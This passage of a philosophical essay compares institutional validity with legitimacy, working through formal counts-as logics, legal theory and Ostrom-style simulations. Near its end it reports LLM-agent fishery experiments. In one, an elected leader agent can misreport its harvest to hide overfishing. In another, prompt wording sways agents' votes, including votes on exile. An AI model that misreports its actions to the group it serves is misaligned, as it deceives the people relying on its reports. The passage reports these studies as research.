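In Jones and Sergot's notation, D_c(u is not treasurer) and D_n(u is treasurer) are both true. The logic ranks neither institution above the other, just as it did not rank the cooperative above the thief's invented institution. Adding a rule to n that n outranks c would not help u refute the members, because they could add the opposite rule to c.

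Kelsen chooses between the two sets of rules by asking which one people actually follow, a fact that lies outside both. The members of a cooperative may not need this test, because they can sue. The state's law regulates how cooperatives elect their officers, and a judge who applies it will reject u's rules. But the judge's ranking of the two sets is valid only under the state's rules, and if somebody has just overthrown the government, there may be no higher court whose authority both sides accept.

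The formal models of change cannot represent a coup as a change. In King and colleagues' model, a rule change takes place only if an active rule gives it effect, so illegal changes do not occur. After the coup, a program running the old rules would still compute a cooperative with an elected treasurer and no u, however many suppliers took his orders. To get any other result, somebody would have to stop that program and start one with the new rules. Anyone with the server password can do this, although no rule in either program grants that power.

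Marino and colleagues' test detects the coup, since u has abilities that no power in the old policy covers. The elected treasurer, who is permanently locked out, also has a power she can no longer exercise. The recommended repairs are to take away u's abilities by getting the office back, and to cancel the treasurer's power. If the members can carry out only the second repair because u has the keys, they abolish the last valid claim to the office. A cooperative that wants its treasurer to keep her claim through a coup would have to exempt her power from the second repair.

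## Does institutional validity amount to legitimacy?

If the members sue u after his coup, a judge will apply the state's law on cooperatives and reject his claim to the office. If u asks why that law should bind him, she can answer that parliament enacted it, and if he asks who gave parliament that power, she can cite the constitution. If he then asks why the constitution should bind him, she may have nothing left to cite.

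### The regress

An auditor who traces one of the treasurer's payments to the miller runs out of rules in the same way. This is the basis of an argument that validity does not amount to legitimacy:

1. An agent has an institutional power only if a rule of the institution confers it.
2. Each rule either took effect because somebody exercised a power to make it, or was simply there at the start.
3. The chain of rules and powers does not go back for ever or run in a circle.
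4. So every power depends on at least one first rule, which nobody made by exercising a power.
5. A formalism takes the first rules as input and works out from them, and from the record of events, which acts are valid.
6. Whether somebody is justified in holding a power depends partly on whether the first rules behind it are justified.
7. So a proof that a power is valid leaves open whether it is legitimate.

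Marino and colleagues build both halves of premise 2 into their model. In it, one power confers another, and rules without a trigger, which they call facts, fix the powers that exist at the start. The Event Calculus uses "initially" for the same purpose.

Premise 3 is safe for these programs because every run starts from some initial state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* points out that any document can declare itself the supreme law, so a constitution does not validate itself by doing so.

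The argument depends mostly on premise 6. A derivation passes on justification much as a proof passes on truth, and a flawless proof from false axioms can have a false conclusion. Validity may still matter a great deal when the starting rules are justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the American philosopher John Rawls thought that an institution can be legitimate without being just. On one reading of his view, a decision that is not fully just can be legitimate because people reached it by a justified procedure. If the cooperative's founding rules are justified, a valid election may be enough to make the treasurer's power legitimate.

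The argument would have little practical importance if first rules were always justified, so it needs a case in which they are not.

### A valid market in people

Suppose a regime lets owners sell people. In the Event Calculus, with X, Y and P standing for any three people, its rules might be:

```
initially(owns(o, p))

holdsAt(pow(sell(X, P, Y)), T) ←
    holdsAt(owns(X, P), T)

initiates(sell(X, P, Y), owns(Y, P), T) ←
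    holdsAt(pow(sell(X, P, Y)), T)

terminates(sell(X, P, Y), owns(X, P), T) ←
    holdsAt(pow(sell(X, P, Y)), T)
```

If o sells p to b at time 3, the computer derives that b owns p at time 4. The program has no bug, and a harbour could use the same rules to register boat sales. The table compares four acts under these rules, assuming they also forbid p to leave.

| Act | Status under the regime's rules | Is the actor justified? |
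|---|---|---|
| o sells p to b | Valid sale | No |
| A kidnapper sells p to b | Void sale | No |
| p walks away | Breach of a prohibition | Yes |
| The enslaved people elect a council, which orders p's release | Void election and void order | Yes |

The regime's rules distinguish the owner from the kidnapper, but only to protect one claimant against another. The last row also shows that an act can be justified without being valid.

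Marino and colleagues' test for formal institutional legitimacy gives an even more uncomfortable result. Under this test, the owner's ability to sell is legitimate because a power covers it. If a modeller includes p's leaving as a transition, p has an ability that no power covers, and the recommended repair is to remove that ability, for instance by locking the door. Granting p the power to leave would need an "independent justification", which is where the case against slavery would have to enter from outside the model.

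Someone might object that a law permitting the sale of people is no law at all, so o never had the power. Validity would then depend on a moral test, and the regime's rules alone would not settle the matter. It would also be harder to describe what happened to p, whom courts and buyers treated as b's property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social institutions calls slavery morally objectionable but still counts it as an institution, though a defective one on a theory that expects institutions to serve some human good.

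The same entry distinguishes "mere institutional rights" from institutional moral rights. A chess player's right to move a pawn one square is a mere institutional right because it depends entirely on the rules of chess. The right to vote is an institutional moral right because it gives effect to a human right to autonomy, and apartheid South Africa violated a moral right when it excluded people from voting. In an executable specification, a programmer would use the same predicate, "pow", for the chess player's move, the citizen's vote and the owner's sale.

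### What the first rule rests on

Legal philosophers have long recognized that the chain of authority has to end, but they disagree about what is at the end. An account of the first rule in that chain could explain why it exists, why people follow it, or why it is justified.

Kelsen's answer is the basic norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the original Constitution of the United States. No higher legal norm authorised anybody to enact it, so anyone who regards it as law has to presuppose that it is valid. Kelsen saw no alternative, because he accepted Hume's principle that no statement about what is implies a statement about what ought to be. In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, Kelsen says that we presuppose the basic norm when we regard the people who made the constitution as "norm-creating authorities". Duxbury (2007) states the basic norm roughly as the norm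 that citizens ought to obey norms validly created in accordance with the historically first constitution.

The notation of Jones and Sergot's 1996 logic makes the role of this presupposition clearer. D_s O F, that F ought to be the case as far as institution s is concerned, does not imply O F. Someone who presupposes the basic norm of s in effect adds the missing step:

D_s O F → O F

She can add the basic norm for the slave-owning regime as easily as for any other legal order. If she adds it for two orders with conflicting demands, she will derive duties that nobody can fulfil together. She then has to choose one order, and the basic norm gives her no reason to prefer either. Kelsen changed his mind about the basic norm late in life, and Duxbury could find no clear explanation of why.

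Hart replaced the presupposition with a fact about what officials do. Every legal system has a rule of recognition, which contains the tests that other rules have to pass. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, he explains that to call a rule valid is to recognise that it passes these tests. The rule of recognition itself is neither valid nor invalid, just as the standard metre bar in Paris cannot be measured against itself. The rule exists because judges and other officials use it. *In Defense of Hart* adds that it also imposes a duty, since the law of a system consists of the norms that its officials have a duty to apply.

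Hart's account therefore explains what it is for a first rule to exist, but not how any particular rule began or whether the rule is justified. The legal philosopher John Gardner calls Hart's story of law's origins a fable, whose accuracy as history does not matter to the argument. *The Concept of Law*, Hart's main book, treats rules as a kind of social practice, and *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law* reports the objection that our duties can go beyond our practices, as our duties to future generations do. People can also share a practice, such as standing back from the kerb before crossing a busy road, without having a rule. Even if the judges of the slave-owning regime apply its statutes consistently and regard this as their duty, p would still be right to leave.

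Searle's answer is collective acceptance by everybody who goes along with an institution, whether or not they hold office. The Stanford entry on social institutions repeats his example of the Soviet government, which stopped functioning as a government once people chose not to obey it. The entry argues that authorities depend on acceptance more than other institutions do, and that a ruler who cannot exercise authority over her subjects does not even have a right to rule. But it also argues that acceptance may not produce everything Searle needs. For example, people could use rare shells as a medium of exchange, each expecting the others to continue, without anybody having a right or a duty concerning shells.

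According to the entry, an institution's rights and duties need general acceptance to survive, but acceptance here means only non-resistance. If the owners have guns and p does not resist, the regime has enough acceptance to exist.

| Account | Why does the first rule exist? | Why do people follow it? | Why is it justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelsen's basic norm | Not explained; lawyers presuppose its validity | Not explained; general obedience is a condition for a valid legal order | Not explained |
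| Hart's rule of recognition | Officials use it | Partly explained: officials regard applying it as their duty | Not explained |
| Searle's collective acceptance | People accept it | Partly explained: they accept it, for whatever reason | Not explained |

All three accounts stop the regress with an assumption, a practice or an attitude, rather than an exercise of power. This is enough for a theory of what law or money is, but none of the three gives p a reason to obey.

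### What a theory of legitimacy adds

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sociologist Max Weber held that a regime is legitimate when its participants believe in it, because it is old, because they have faith in its leaders, or because they trust its legality. Such belief makes a social order more stable than self-interest or habit would. Weber's notion is descriptive, and a researcher can measure legitimacy in this sense with a survey.

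Weber's notion of legitimacy still relies on the normative one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of political authority explains that a state has de facto authority when people generally obey it because many of them, or at least its officials, believe it has authority in the normative sense. That belief might be false, and a survey of how many people hold it cannot show whether it is true.

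The legal philosopher William Edmundson has proposed that if an authority by its nature claims something, then that claim is true when the authority is legitimate. On this condition, an institution that claims to create duties is legitimate only if it does create them. In the notation above, D_s O F → O F must then be true of a legitimate institution, whereas Kelsen required only that lawyers presuppose it. Theories of legitimacy differ over what could make it true.

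The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority is justified by the service it provides to the people it directs. They already have reasons for acting, and the authority is justified if they are likely to comply with those reasons better by following its directives than by judging for themselves. Its directives should then replace most of their own reasoning about what to do. The seven members of the cooperative want to pay their suppliers on time and keep enough in the account for rent. If they do this more reliably by letting the treasurer decide than by each making payments, she has authority over them in this matter. The owner's orders fail this test because obeying them does not help p act on p's own reasons.

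Raz's test gives a less obvious result after the coup. Suppose u is a much better bookkeeper than the elected treasurer. The members may then comply better with their own reasons by following his instructions about payments, even though he took the office by force. They could reply that they also have reasons to decide together who runs their cooperative, and that u's rule prevents them from acting on those reasons. Scott Hershovitz makes a related criticism of Raz, arguing that democracies do not sharply divide people into those who bind and those who are bound.

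Consent theory reaches the members' conclusion more directly. The English philosopher John Locke held that nobody comes under another's political power without consenting, and that consent can be tacit. He also held that an authority that suspends natural law is illegitimate whatever people have agreed to. Hume objected that actual states have almost always arisen from violence. The philosopher John Simmons still holds that a particular state has legitimacy only over those who have actually consented to it, although he thinks having a state may be morally better than having none. Others, following Immanuel Kant, ask whether people could or would consent under suitable conditions, but Simmons replies that this confuses justifying an institution with legitimising it.

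Consent suits a cooperative better than a state, because each member chose to join. It might even end the regress, if the founders could bind themselves by an agreement that needs no earlier rule. Raz thinks they could, because to promise is to communicate an intention to take on an obligation by that very communication, and people can do this without a convention about promising. Lewinsohn (2024), in *The 'natural unintelligibility' of normative powers*, argues that they cannot. He develops an argument of Hume's to claim that a rational and informed person cannot promise without relying on conventional norms that give an act such as signing its significance. If he is right, the founders needed a rule about what counts as agreeing before they could agree. Lewinsohn leaves open whether such conventions are morally binding, so the founders' agreement would also need some further ground.

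David Beetham's *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) combines several of these ideas by treating legitimacy as having three parts: power conforms to rules, people can justify the rules, and those subject to the power express consent to it. Against Weber, Beetham says that a power relationship is legitimate "because it can be justified in terms of" people's beliefs, not because people believe it is legitimate. A researcher who follows Beetham has to find out what people believe about good government and check whether the regime fits those beliefs.

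The next table shows how much of each theory a counts-as formalism could record.

| What the theory requires | Source | What a formalism can record | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity to rules | Beetham | All of it, given the first rules | Whether the first rules are good ones |
| Belief in the regime | Weber | Survey results, entered as facts | Whether the belief is true |
| Rules that people can justify from their own beliefs | Beetham | The beliefs people state, and which rules they cite them for | Whether the beliefs really support the rules |
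| Consent | Locke, Simmons, Beetham | Who consented, when, and to which text | Whether they were free and informed |
| Better compliance with people's own reasons | Raz | The directives, and who followed them | What reasons people have |

### Recording acceptance

One possible reply to the regress argument is to put the members' acceptance into the logic, as Lorini and colleagues do. A modeller could then require that the people subject to a rule accept it. This would rule out the institution that the thief declares for himself, provided that the modeller counts everyone whose money he wants to move as subject to its rules, and not only those who act as members.

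That proviso matters for the slave-owning regime too. If only the owners count as its members, they may all accept its rules, and the logic will represent the rules as fully accepted. To get the right result, the modeller has to include p among those whose acceptance counts. She also needs a rule about what counts as accepting, since p might be silent out of agreement or fear. Both choices are first rules of the model, and the owners would choose differently.

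Some philosophers defend acceptance as a source of legitimacy. Song argues in *Legitimacy as Affirmation* that citizens who affirm a state "in effect license that state" to exercise coercive power against them, even if they never consented to it. This seems plausible for a cooperative whose members say every year that they are happy with how it works. But the licence covers only those who give it. If six members affirm the rules and the seventh does not, the six have no obvious authority over her under Song's argument. Tommie Shelby similarly observes that a society's institutions often lack legitimacy from the point of view of oppressed minorities, who rightly see that the social order is unjust.

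*Critical Responsiveness* (2025) attempts to derive a verdict on a political order's normative legitimacy from a social-scientific description of it, without moral premises, by critiquing ideology on epistemic grounds. If this approach succeeds, it would weaken the claim that people's attitudes can never settle whether a political order is legitimate. A formalism would then need to represent how people came to hold their beliefs, which none of the counts-as logics does.

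### Placing a higher institution above the first

Another reply is to judge one institution by the rules of another. Thomas King's dissertation *Governing Governance* develops this idea for multi-level governance, in which the rules of higher institutions apply to the rules that lower ones make. National laws regulate people and companies, European directives regulate national laws, and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights ranks above both. Higher rules are more abstract than lower ones, so a program needs a way to connect them, and King uses counts-as rules to do it.

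His main case is the Data Retention Directive. It required member states to make communications providers store metadata, such as the time of a phone call, for between 6 and 24 months. The European Court of Justice found that it violated the Charter. King reconstructs the judgment in steps:

- Storing metadata counts as storing personal data.
- Storing personal data without the person's consent counts as processing it unfairly.
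- The Charter requires fair processing of personal data.
- So, where a person has not consented, a duty to store her metadata is a duty to process data unfairly, and the Charter does not allow lower institutions to impose it.

If she has consented, the second step fails and the conflict disappears. King's framework can also search for the smallest changes that would make a lower institution's rules comply, so that designers keep as much of their original purpose as possible.

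This improves on a single list of rules. With a charter that forbids any rule empowering one person to sell another, a program would automatically flag the slave-owning regime's rules before anybody is sold. Flagging the rules would not by itself void the sales. King treats charters and directives as constraints on what legislators *should* enact, so o can still sell p until a court acts, which may mean fining the legislator or annulling the rule.

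The same question applies to the charter, because people made that too. Suppose slave-owners control the higher institution and its charter forbids member states to free anyone. If one state abolishes slavery, the same program flags the abolition as non-compliant, and the smallest change that restores compliance may be to repeal it. King's method correctly determines whether lower rules comply with higher ones, regardless of which rules are better.

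The connecting rules also raise the question of legitimacy. "Storing personal data without consent counts as unfair processing" is an interpretation, and a government that wants the metadata might dispute it. A modeller who writes this sentence into the program has already decided most of the case. King makes the same point from the user's side when he says that a designer can predict a court's verdict only if they share the same rules, including unwritten interpretations.

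### Writing justification into the rules

A more direct reply is to add a predicate for justification and make legitimacy depend on it:

```
holdsAt(legitimate(A), T) ←
    holdsAt(pow(A), T), not unjustified(A)

unjustified(sell(X, P, Y)) ← person(P)
```

With these rules the program derives that o's power to sell p is valid but not legitimate. A bank or a court could use the first result, and a critic could use the second. The moral assumption is also stated in its own line, where anyone can dispute it. Two groups that disagree about values could share the rules for validity and keep separate lists of what is unjustified.

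Slave-owners could add a rule to the program that only free people count as persons, and it would then classify every sale of a slave as legitimate. Nothing in the formalism favours one definition of "person" over the other. The program is useful because it applies somebody's values consistently, but whoever chose those values needs a reason for them that others should accept.

Perhaps the list should contain only reasons that everyone could share. Rawls held that political power is legitimate only when people exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational, can endorse. To program this condition, somebody has to define "reasonable". According to the Stanford entry on legitimacy, those who require agreement on substantive reasons in a society with deep moral and religious disagreements must either define reasonable people very narrowly or accept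 that the state can legitimately coerce people in very few matters.

We can also treat morality as another institution, m, with its own counts-as rules. This fits with the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum's argument that legitimate authority is a moral power in Hohfeld's sense, whose correlative is a liability and not a duty to obey. In c, the treasurer's signature would spend the cooperative's money, and in m it would change what the members owe the miller. A power would then be legitimate if it had the appropriate counterpart in m.

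For m to be morality, and not just the opinions of whoever wrote its rules, D_m F → F would have to be true. Kelsen presupposed the same kind of step for the law, and adding it as an axiom would again assume what needs to be shown. Applbaum's comparison helps with the structure of legitimacy, such as whom a moral power affects and whether it comes with a duty to obey, but it does not supply the contents of m.

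### The case for stopping at validity

One can accept the regress argument and conclude that formal systems should encode validity and leave justification to people. The miller has good reason to want this, because he needs to know whether he has been paid before he delivers flour. If the answer depended on whether the cooperative's constitution was just, he would have to settle that question first. Members who disagree about whether the rules are just can still agree on what the rules are, and then argue about changing them.

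Separating validity from legitimacy also helps critics of an institution. Abolitionists campaigning against slave sales had to be able to say that the law allowed those sales. A program that removed unjust powers from its output would mislead p, because b's claim on her would seem to have disappeared while b could still have her arrested. And a programmer who decides which powers are legitimate has a good deal of power herself, often without having been elected.

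A stronger version of this view holds that rule is legitimate only if there is a public record of what is valid. If nobody can find out who holds which power, nobody can tell whether a ruler has exceeded hers. After the coup, for example, the minutes of the last election are the best evidence the members have against u. King gives a related reason for formalising how institutions change, which is that citizens who apply the same reasoning to the same rules can all know which changes have taken effect. Conformity to rules is the first of Beetham's three parts of legitimacy, and Rawls's principle requires power to follow a constitution, although he allows an unwritten one. Even Raz's account seems to need something similar, because people cannot follow an authority's directives without knowing which ones are genuine.

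The claim that legitimate power needs a public record is too strong for small groups. Seven friends who run an allotment together may share power fairly without writing anything down. The claim is more convincing for states, companies and large networks of software agents, whose members cannot simply ask one another. Even there, a public record is not enough. A register of enslaved people is a public record of validity, and it would have made buyers more willing to buy and escape harder. How much a record protects people depends on whether those subject to the rules can read it and act on what they find, so it also matters who takes part in making the rules.

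So the division of labour is reasonable, provided that designers do not call valid powers legitimate without qualification. "Formal institutional legitimacy" is accurate as Marino and colleagues define it, but a manager who reads on a dashboard that her system is "legitimate" will probably not think of that definition.

Designers could also record the first rules and facts on which each result depends. A program that works backwards from a question already finds the rules and initial facts it uses, so it could print those that nobody made by exercising a power, and who entered them. For a payment to the miller, the list might contain the founders' statutes and the state's law on cooperatives. For the sale of p, it would include the assumptions that o owned p at time 0 and that owners have the power to sell people. Anyone who wanted to challenge the sale would then know which assumptions to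 attack and who had made them, although the list would not prove either assumption wrong.

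## Can agents that write their own rules make them legitimate?

Every institution starts with some rules that nobody made by exercising an institutional power. Its members may be able to change those rules later, and the rules in force then depend partly on the choices of the people who live under them. Several theories of legitimacy treat consent or participation as a reason to consider a power legitimate, so a formalism might represent legitimacy as well as validity by letting agents choose their own rules. Most researchers who have tried this start from the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on communities that share a natural resource.

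### Eight principles from the field

Many people can draw on a fishery or an irrigation channel, but what one of them takes is lost to the rest. Game theory predicts that self-interested users will ruin such a common-pool resource, although this is in nobody's long-term interest. The usual remedies are to divide the resource into private property or to put a central authority in charge. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom argued from extensive fieldwork that users can instead manage a resource through institutions they set up themselves, as communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the United States had done. Some of these institutions lasted, and Ostrom identified eight principles behind those that did.

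In 2012, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, wrote six of the eight as Event Calculus rules.

| Principle | What it requires | Counterpart in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | It is clear who has a right to the resource, and where the resource ends | A gatekeeper has the power to admit and exclude members |
| Fit | The rules for taking and contributing suit local conditions | The method of sharing can change with the level of the resource |
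| Collective choice | People affected by the everyday rules take part in choosing and changing them | Members have the power to vote on the method of sharing |
| Monitoring | Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users | The head appoints a member as monitor |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and grow | Repeat offenders face higher sanction levels |
| Conflict resolution | Disputes are quick and cheap to settle | A member under sanction has the power to appeal |
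| Recognition | Outside authorities do not challenge the users' control of their institution | None, because the model has no outside authorities |
| Nesting | Large systems consist of layers of smaller ones | None, because the model has one layer |

Ostrom studied why some institutions endure, so her evidence is about endurance. Michael Cox and colleagues later confirmed her design principles with small adjustments, such as splitting three of them into two parts each. Other researchers have extended her analysis to more than 30 factors that affect whether an institution lasts.

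Collective choice and recognition bear most directly on legitimacy. Collective choice gives people a say in the rules that bind them. Recognition concerns the relation between an institution and the powers around it, and *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes it as respect for the users' right to govern themselves. The cooperative needs both, because its members want to choose their own treasurer and need the bank and the state to accept their choice.

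### Changing a rule by vote

Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern what people take and contribute day to day, collective-choice rules govern how people select the operational rules, and constitutional rules determine who can make the collective-choice rules, and how. People usually change rules at one level while the rules above stay fixed, and higher rules are harder to change.

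Alexander Artikis had already designed a framework with a similar structure. Agents taking part in a protocol can start a second protocol to change the rules of the first, and a third to change the rules of the second. The designer specifies when agents can start these protocols, who takes part, and which features of the rules they can change.

Pitt and colleagues use this framework to let members change how they share a resource. One method is a queue, in which the head serves members in turn and gives each what she asked for. Another is a ration, which caps each member's share. Members have the power to vote on the method under the same conditions as in the cooperative's ballot. In the same notation, and with some details left out, the rules that give their vote its effect are:

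```
holdsAt(obliged(declare(C, W, method)), T) ←
    holdsAt(head(C), T), holdsAt(status(method) = closed, T),
    winner(method, W, T)

initiates(declare(C, W, method), method = W, T) ←
    holdsAt(pow(declare(C, W, method)), T)

holdsAt(pow(allocate(C, A, D)), T) ←
    holdsAt(head(C), T), holdsAt(next(A), T),
    holdsAt(demanded(A) = D, T), holdsAt(method = queue, T)

holdsAt(pow(allocate(C, A, R)), T) ←
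    holdsAt(head(C), T), holdsAt(next(A), T),
    holdsAt(demanded(A) = D, T), holdsAt(method = ration(Q), T),
    R = min(D, Q)
```

The method of sharing is a fluent, so a valid declaration can change it. Suppose the method is a queue and the head, c, opens a ballot at time 1. Members a and b vote for a ration of 30 units at times 2 and 3, and c closes the ballot at time 4 and declares the result at time 5. If a has asked for 50 units and is next in line, c has the power to allocate her 50 through time 5, but only 30 from time 6. The members have changed c's power without anyone editing the program.

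However, the agents can choose only from methods that the designer has written. They can also vote on how to count votes, for instance by replacing a plurality rule with a Borda count, which gives points for each place in a voter's ranking, but nobody can change the method used to count that vote. Pitt and colleagues leave constitutional rules for later work and propose treating them as constraints on which combinations of rules are possible.

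The rules on punishment use the distinction between power and permission. When a monitor reports that a member has taken more than her allocation, her count of offences goes up by one, and the head gains the power to impose a sanction at that level. A sanctioned member has no power to demand resources, so her requests are void. The head can lift the sanction, but the count remains, so her next offence carries a higher level of sanction. In one version, the gatekeeper has the power to exclude any member at any time but is permitted to do so only when her sanctions have reached a set level. An arbitrary exclusion would therefore be forbidden but valid. In another version, the gatekeeper has no power to exclude a member unless the members have voted for it.

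A sanctioned member can appeal to the head, who imposed the sanction. The head also opens the ballots, declares their results, and appoints the monitor and the gatekeeper. Pitt and colleagues assume that a separate process, which they do not model, has chosen the head.

### A hundred members and a shared pool

To test the principles, Pitt and colleagues simulated 120 agents, 100 of them members, and a pool of up to 10,000 units. Each member asked for 50 units on average in nine steps out of ten, so together they wanted about 4,500 units per step. The pool's refill rate changed every 50 steps, with at most 3,500 units in lean periods and more than 4,500 in good ones. Each run ended when the pool was empty, no members remained, or 500 steps had passed. The researchers ran each setting 100 times.

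In the harder settings, half the members might take up to 20 per cent more than their allocation, and 5 per cent of members took the wrong amount by mistake. In every setting, half the outsiders stole from the pool. The table's last column gives the total all agents took over a run, in thousands of units. The theoretical maximum was 2,002.

| Members | Principles switched on | How long the institutions lasted | Total taken |
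|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | Boundaries | All collapsed after about 140 steps | 597 |
| All honest | Boundaries, fit | A fifth lasted more than twice as long | 780 |
| All honest | Boundaries, fit, collective choice | All lasted to the end | 1,993 |
| Half cheat, some err | Boundaries, fit, collective choice | Four fifths collapsed before step 140, the rest soon after step 300 | 765 |
| Half cheat, some err | The same, plus monitoring | Very few collapsed | 1,000 |
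| Half cheat, some err | The same, plus graduated sanctions | None collapsed | 1,537 |
| Half cheat, some err | The same, plus appeals | Very few collapsed | 1,581 |

Monitoring without graduated sanctions saved the pool, but the gatekeeper excluded members after one reported offence, and far more than 50 of the 100 had to leave. Only 50 were cheats, so many of those excluded had merely made a mistake. Graduated sanctions kept many more members in the institution, and appeals kept more still.

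The increase from 780 to 1,993 when members can vote is evidence for frequent adjustment, but not necessarily for participation. In the runs without collective choice, an outside agent chose the sharing method by the same process as the members, but only once every 50 steps instead of at every step. Pitt and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the outside agent's slow response to changes in the environment. An outside agent that reconsidered the method at every step might have done just as well, but the researchers did not run that comparison.

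Monitoring could also ruin an institution. Checking one member took 50 units from the pool, so checking a tenth of the members took about 500 per step. When all members were honest, this emptied the pool before step 150 in every run, while checking one member in a hundred did little damage. When half the members cheated and nobody made mistakes, checking a tenth of the members saved 70 per cent of the institutions, and checking one in a hundred saved none.

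Pitt and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for enduring institutions of this kind. Honest members did best without monitoring, and adding appeals brought back a few early collapses that graduated sanctions alone had prevented. The experiments also added principles in a fixed order, so they do not show what happens when an institution has sanctions and appeals but no vote.

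### Several kinds of claim

An institution can last a long time while sharing its resources unfairly. In a second project, also from 2012, Pitt, Schaumeier, Dídac Busquets and Sam Macbeth used the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's theory of distributive justice. Pitt and Mertzani (2024) explain the method in their lecture *Distributive Justice*. Rescher listed seven "canons" for treating people: as equals, or according to their needs, their productive contribution, their efforts and sacrifices, the social usefulness of their services, supply and demand, or their abilities and achievements. He thought no canon was adequate alone, so people have to work out which ones give rise to legitimate claims in each situation and how to combine them.

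The program measures six of the canons from an agent's record and leaves out ability. For example, it measures contribution by how much the agent has put into the pool, effort by how many rounds it has been present, and useful service by how long it has been head. It treats each canon as a voter in a Borda count, giving agents points by their rank under that canon. An agent's score is the sum of its points, each multiplied by the canon's weight. The program then meets requests in full, in order of score, until nothing is left.

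Pitt and Mertzani give an example with three agents and three canons of equal weight:

| Agent | Points from canon 1 | Points from canon 2 | Points from canon 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| a2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.00 |
| a3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.33 |

Agent a3 comes first in the queue. The agents then vote on the canons, and each prefers the canons that gave it the most points. Canon 1 gets 5.5 points, canon 2 gets 6 and canon 3 gets 6.5. Canon 1 is below the average of 6, so its weight falls. The weight of canon 3, which most favoured a3, rises for the next round. However, the resources a3 has received will reduce its claim as an equal, which depends on past allocations.

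Pitt and Mertzani report that this system did better than random allocation, rationing, and the same canons with fixed weights. It was the only one under which the institution lasted and compliant agents benefited. Single rounds were often quite unequal, with some agents getting everything they asked for and others nothing. Over many rounds the totals evened out, and the system was fairer than rationing or fixed weights on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality.

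A legitimate claim in Rescher's sense is a claim to a share of something, not a right to hold power. The two interact in this system because the longer an agent serves as head, the stronger its claim to resources from the pool. The head also declares the results of votes, so it has both a motive and an opportunity to entrench itself.

Kurka, Pitt and Ober (2019), in *Knowledge Management for Self-Organised Resource Allocation*, see a fundamental dilemma in designing systems whose members write their own rules. Communities that share energy or workspace have to modify their rules as their values change, so the designer cannot restrict them too much. But fewer restrictions make it easier for a few members to rewrite the rules for their own benefit. Pitt has also looked to Athenian democracy, Ober's subject, for ways a community can manage what its members know. Pitt and Diaconescu (2017), in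 *Interactional Justice for Sustainable Management of Common-Pool Resources*, argue that systems of connected devices contain a commons of knowledge as well as a commons of resources, and that Ostrom's principles can govern both. Members who cannot see the records behind their allocations are unlikely to notice that somebody has rigged them.

### Language models as legislators

In Pitt's simulations, agents choose between rules written by the designer. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents based on language models write the rules. Five agents fish in a lake for up to 12 rounds. After each harvest, the remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven units per round and drops out permanently if it cannot cover a shortfall from its savings.

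Between harvests, agents hold a discussion and can propose laws as short Python programs. A law can change catch limits, fines, savings, the common treasury, or who is a member. Software tests each law on a copy of the fishery and shows voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approves, the law runs in every later round. Agents have less power in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), where they elect a leader whose agenda guides the discussion. Each agent still decides its own catch, so the leader has influence but little institutional power. The leader can also misreport its harvest to hide overfishing.

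Rehm tested eight models, most of them small, in 40 runs per condition. When the lake could easily feed everybody, groups that could make laws survived without anyone starving in 75 per cent of runs, compared with 52.5 per cent for groups that could not. The difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the harshest condition, the lake's capacity fell until it could support only four agents. Groups that could make laws then survived without anyone starving in 2.5 per cent of runs, and the other groups never did.

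Across all three conditions, 17 per cent of the agents' proposals would have exiled somebody named in the preview, but voters passed only 1.6 per cent of these. Giving the models time to reason and the group a starting treasury of 100 units raised survival in the harshest condition to 27.5 per cent. With the treasury, agents almost stopped proposing exile and redistributed the money. When one agent could enact laws alone, survival was 15 per cent, which was higher than under majority voting, but not significantly. If endurance is the measure of legitimacy, the dictator was more legitimate than the majority, which would be a strange conclusion.

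Rehm also tested what moves the voters by asking them about many versions of a single law. When the preview named the agent that the law would remove immediately, 8.3 per cent of votes were in favour. When the same removal would happen only in a later round, so that the preview showed no effects, 54.7 per cent were in favour. Two thirds of those who voted on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had not overlooked it. Showing them the law's full source code did not close the gap.

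A sentence in the prompt could matter even more. In the harshest condition, agents voted to accept their own removal 91 per cent of the time when the prompt appealed to a duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent of the time when it told them to act in their own interest. Procedure also affected their votes. Approval for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points when the prompt said that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the law provided. It fell by only 10 points when the prompt said that the agent would not survive.

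For a vote to make a law legitimate by consent, it should express what the voters want. Here, whoever writes a prompt or a preview can largely determine the outcome without holding any power under the rules, much as someone who controls the record of a ballot can. Framing can sway people too, but the person who writes an election poster does not usually also determine the voters' dispositions.

### Who gets a vote, and whose view it expresses

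Voting on rules provides some of what theories of legitimacy require. If the cooperative's members vote each year on the treasurer's spending limit, an auditor who traces a payment back will find their latest vote instead of a number the founders chose. A program can record who voted and whether the count was correct, which covers much of what a fair procedure involves.

Agents cannot settle by voting who is entitled to vote, since someone must already be entitled before the first ballot. In the simulations, the designer made 100 agents members and 20 agents outsiders. The program eliminated outsiders it caught taking from the pool, and nobody considered whether they had a claim to it.

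Participation, like acceptance, has to include the people subject to a power, and Ostrom's principle of clear boundaries does not require that. In the regime that lets owners sell people, the owners could follow every one of Ostrom's principles. They could define precisely who is an owner, vote on how to share the labour of the enslaved, appoint monitors from among themselves, fine members who take more than their share, and hear appeals. Their institution might last for generations and satisfy all its members. Recognition by neighbouring states would make things worse for p, the enslaved person, because states that respected the owners' right to govern themselves would send p back.

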